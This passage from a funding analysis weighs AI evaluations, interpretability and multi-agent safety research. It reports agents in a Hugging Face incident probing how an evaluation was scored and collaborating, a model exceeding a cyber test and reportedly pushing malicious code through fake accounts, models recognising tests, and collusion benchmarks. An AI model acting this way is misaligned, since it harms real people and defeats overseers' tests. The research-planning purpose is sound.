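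The strongest evidence from outside a planned experiment comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and that the agents worked together towards goals they could not have achieved alone.

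The incident shows that agents can form a large, harmful group without anyone planning it, but it is one case from one company, and the investigation was short. Because all the agents came from the same developer, funders can learn little from it about how agents with different owners behave.

Evidence about very large networks of agents is weaker still. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that links between agents could make the knock-on effects of cyberattacks harder to predict. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund work on which networks are fragile and on failures that many similar agents might share. These concerns are reasonable, but the subject has few results so far, so it is uncertain what a grant to study them would produce. Anthropic says it is also very uncertain about how agents will interact at scale.

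### How the areas depend on each other

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows why funders can't judge the three areas entirely separately. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

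Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The models may have had better training, or they may have recognised the test. Running the same test more often would not settle this, because the models would behave well under either explanation. Researchers would have to make the test more realistic or look inside the models for signs that they recognised it.

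Interpretability can raise the value of evaluations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of evaluations would do 10 units of good if models always behaved naturally. If models recognise the tests 20% of the time and those results are worthless, the evaluations do 8 units of good. An interpretability tool that makes half of the worthless results usable adds 1 unit. If the funder doubles the number of evaluations, the same tool adds 2 units. Each area is worth more when the other has funding, so the best choice for a single grant depends on what other funders are supporting.

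More realistic tests also seem to reduce test awareness, although the Google DeepMind team thinks it will be very hard to keep making them realistic enough. The argument for interpretability also supports some kinds more than others. Evaluators have so far benefited from probes, simple changes to a model's internal activity and rough descriptions of that activity, none of which required a complete explanation of the model.

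Interpretability researchers need evaluations too. Anthropic used the model with a hidden motive to check whether its new method worked, and the test for harmful intentions revealed the weakness of sparse autoencoders. Without tests like these, a funder would have to judge an interpretability project by how convincing its explanations sounded.

Multi-agent researchers borrow methods from both evaluations and interpretability. *Colosseum* is a test of collusion, and NARCBench uses probes to detect it. Their results also show where ordinary evaluations fall short. If agents check less carefully in a team, a company that tests each agent alone will overestimate how safe the team is. Interpretability and evaluations of single models can progress without multi-agent research, but multi-agent researchers would struggle without ways to test and monitor the agents. An evaluations grant that includes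 tests of groups could therefore help multi-agent safety as much as a grant specifically for multi-agent research.
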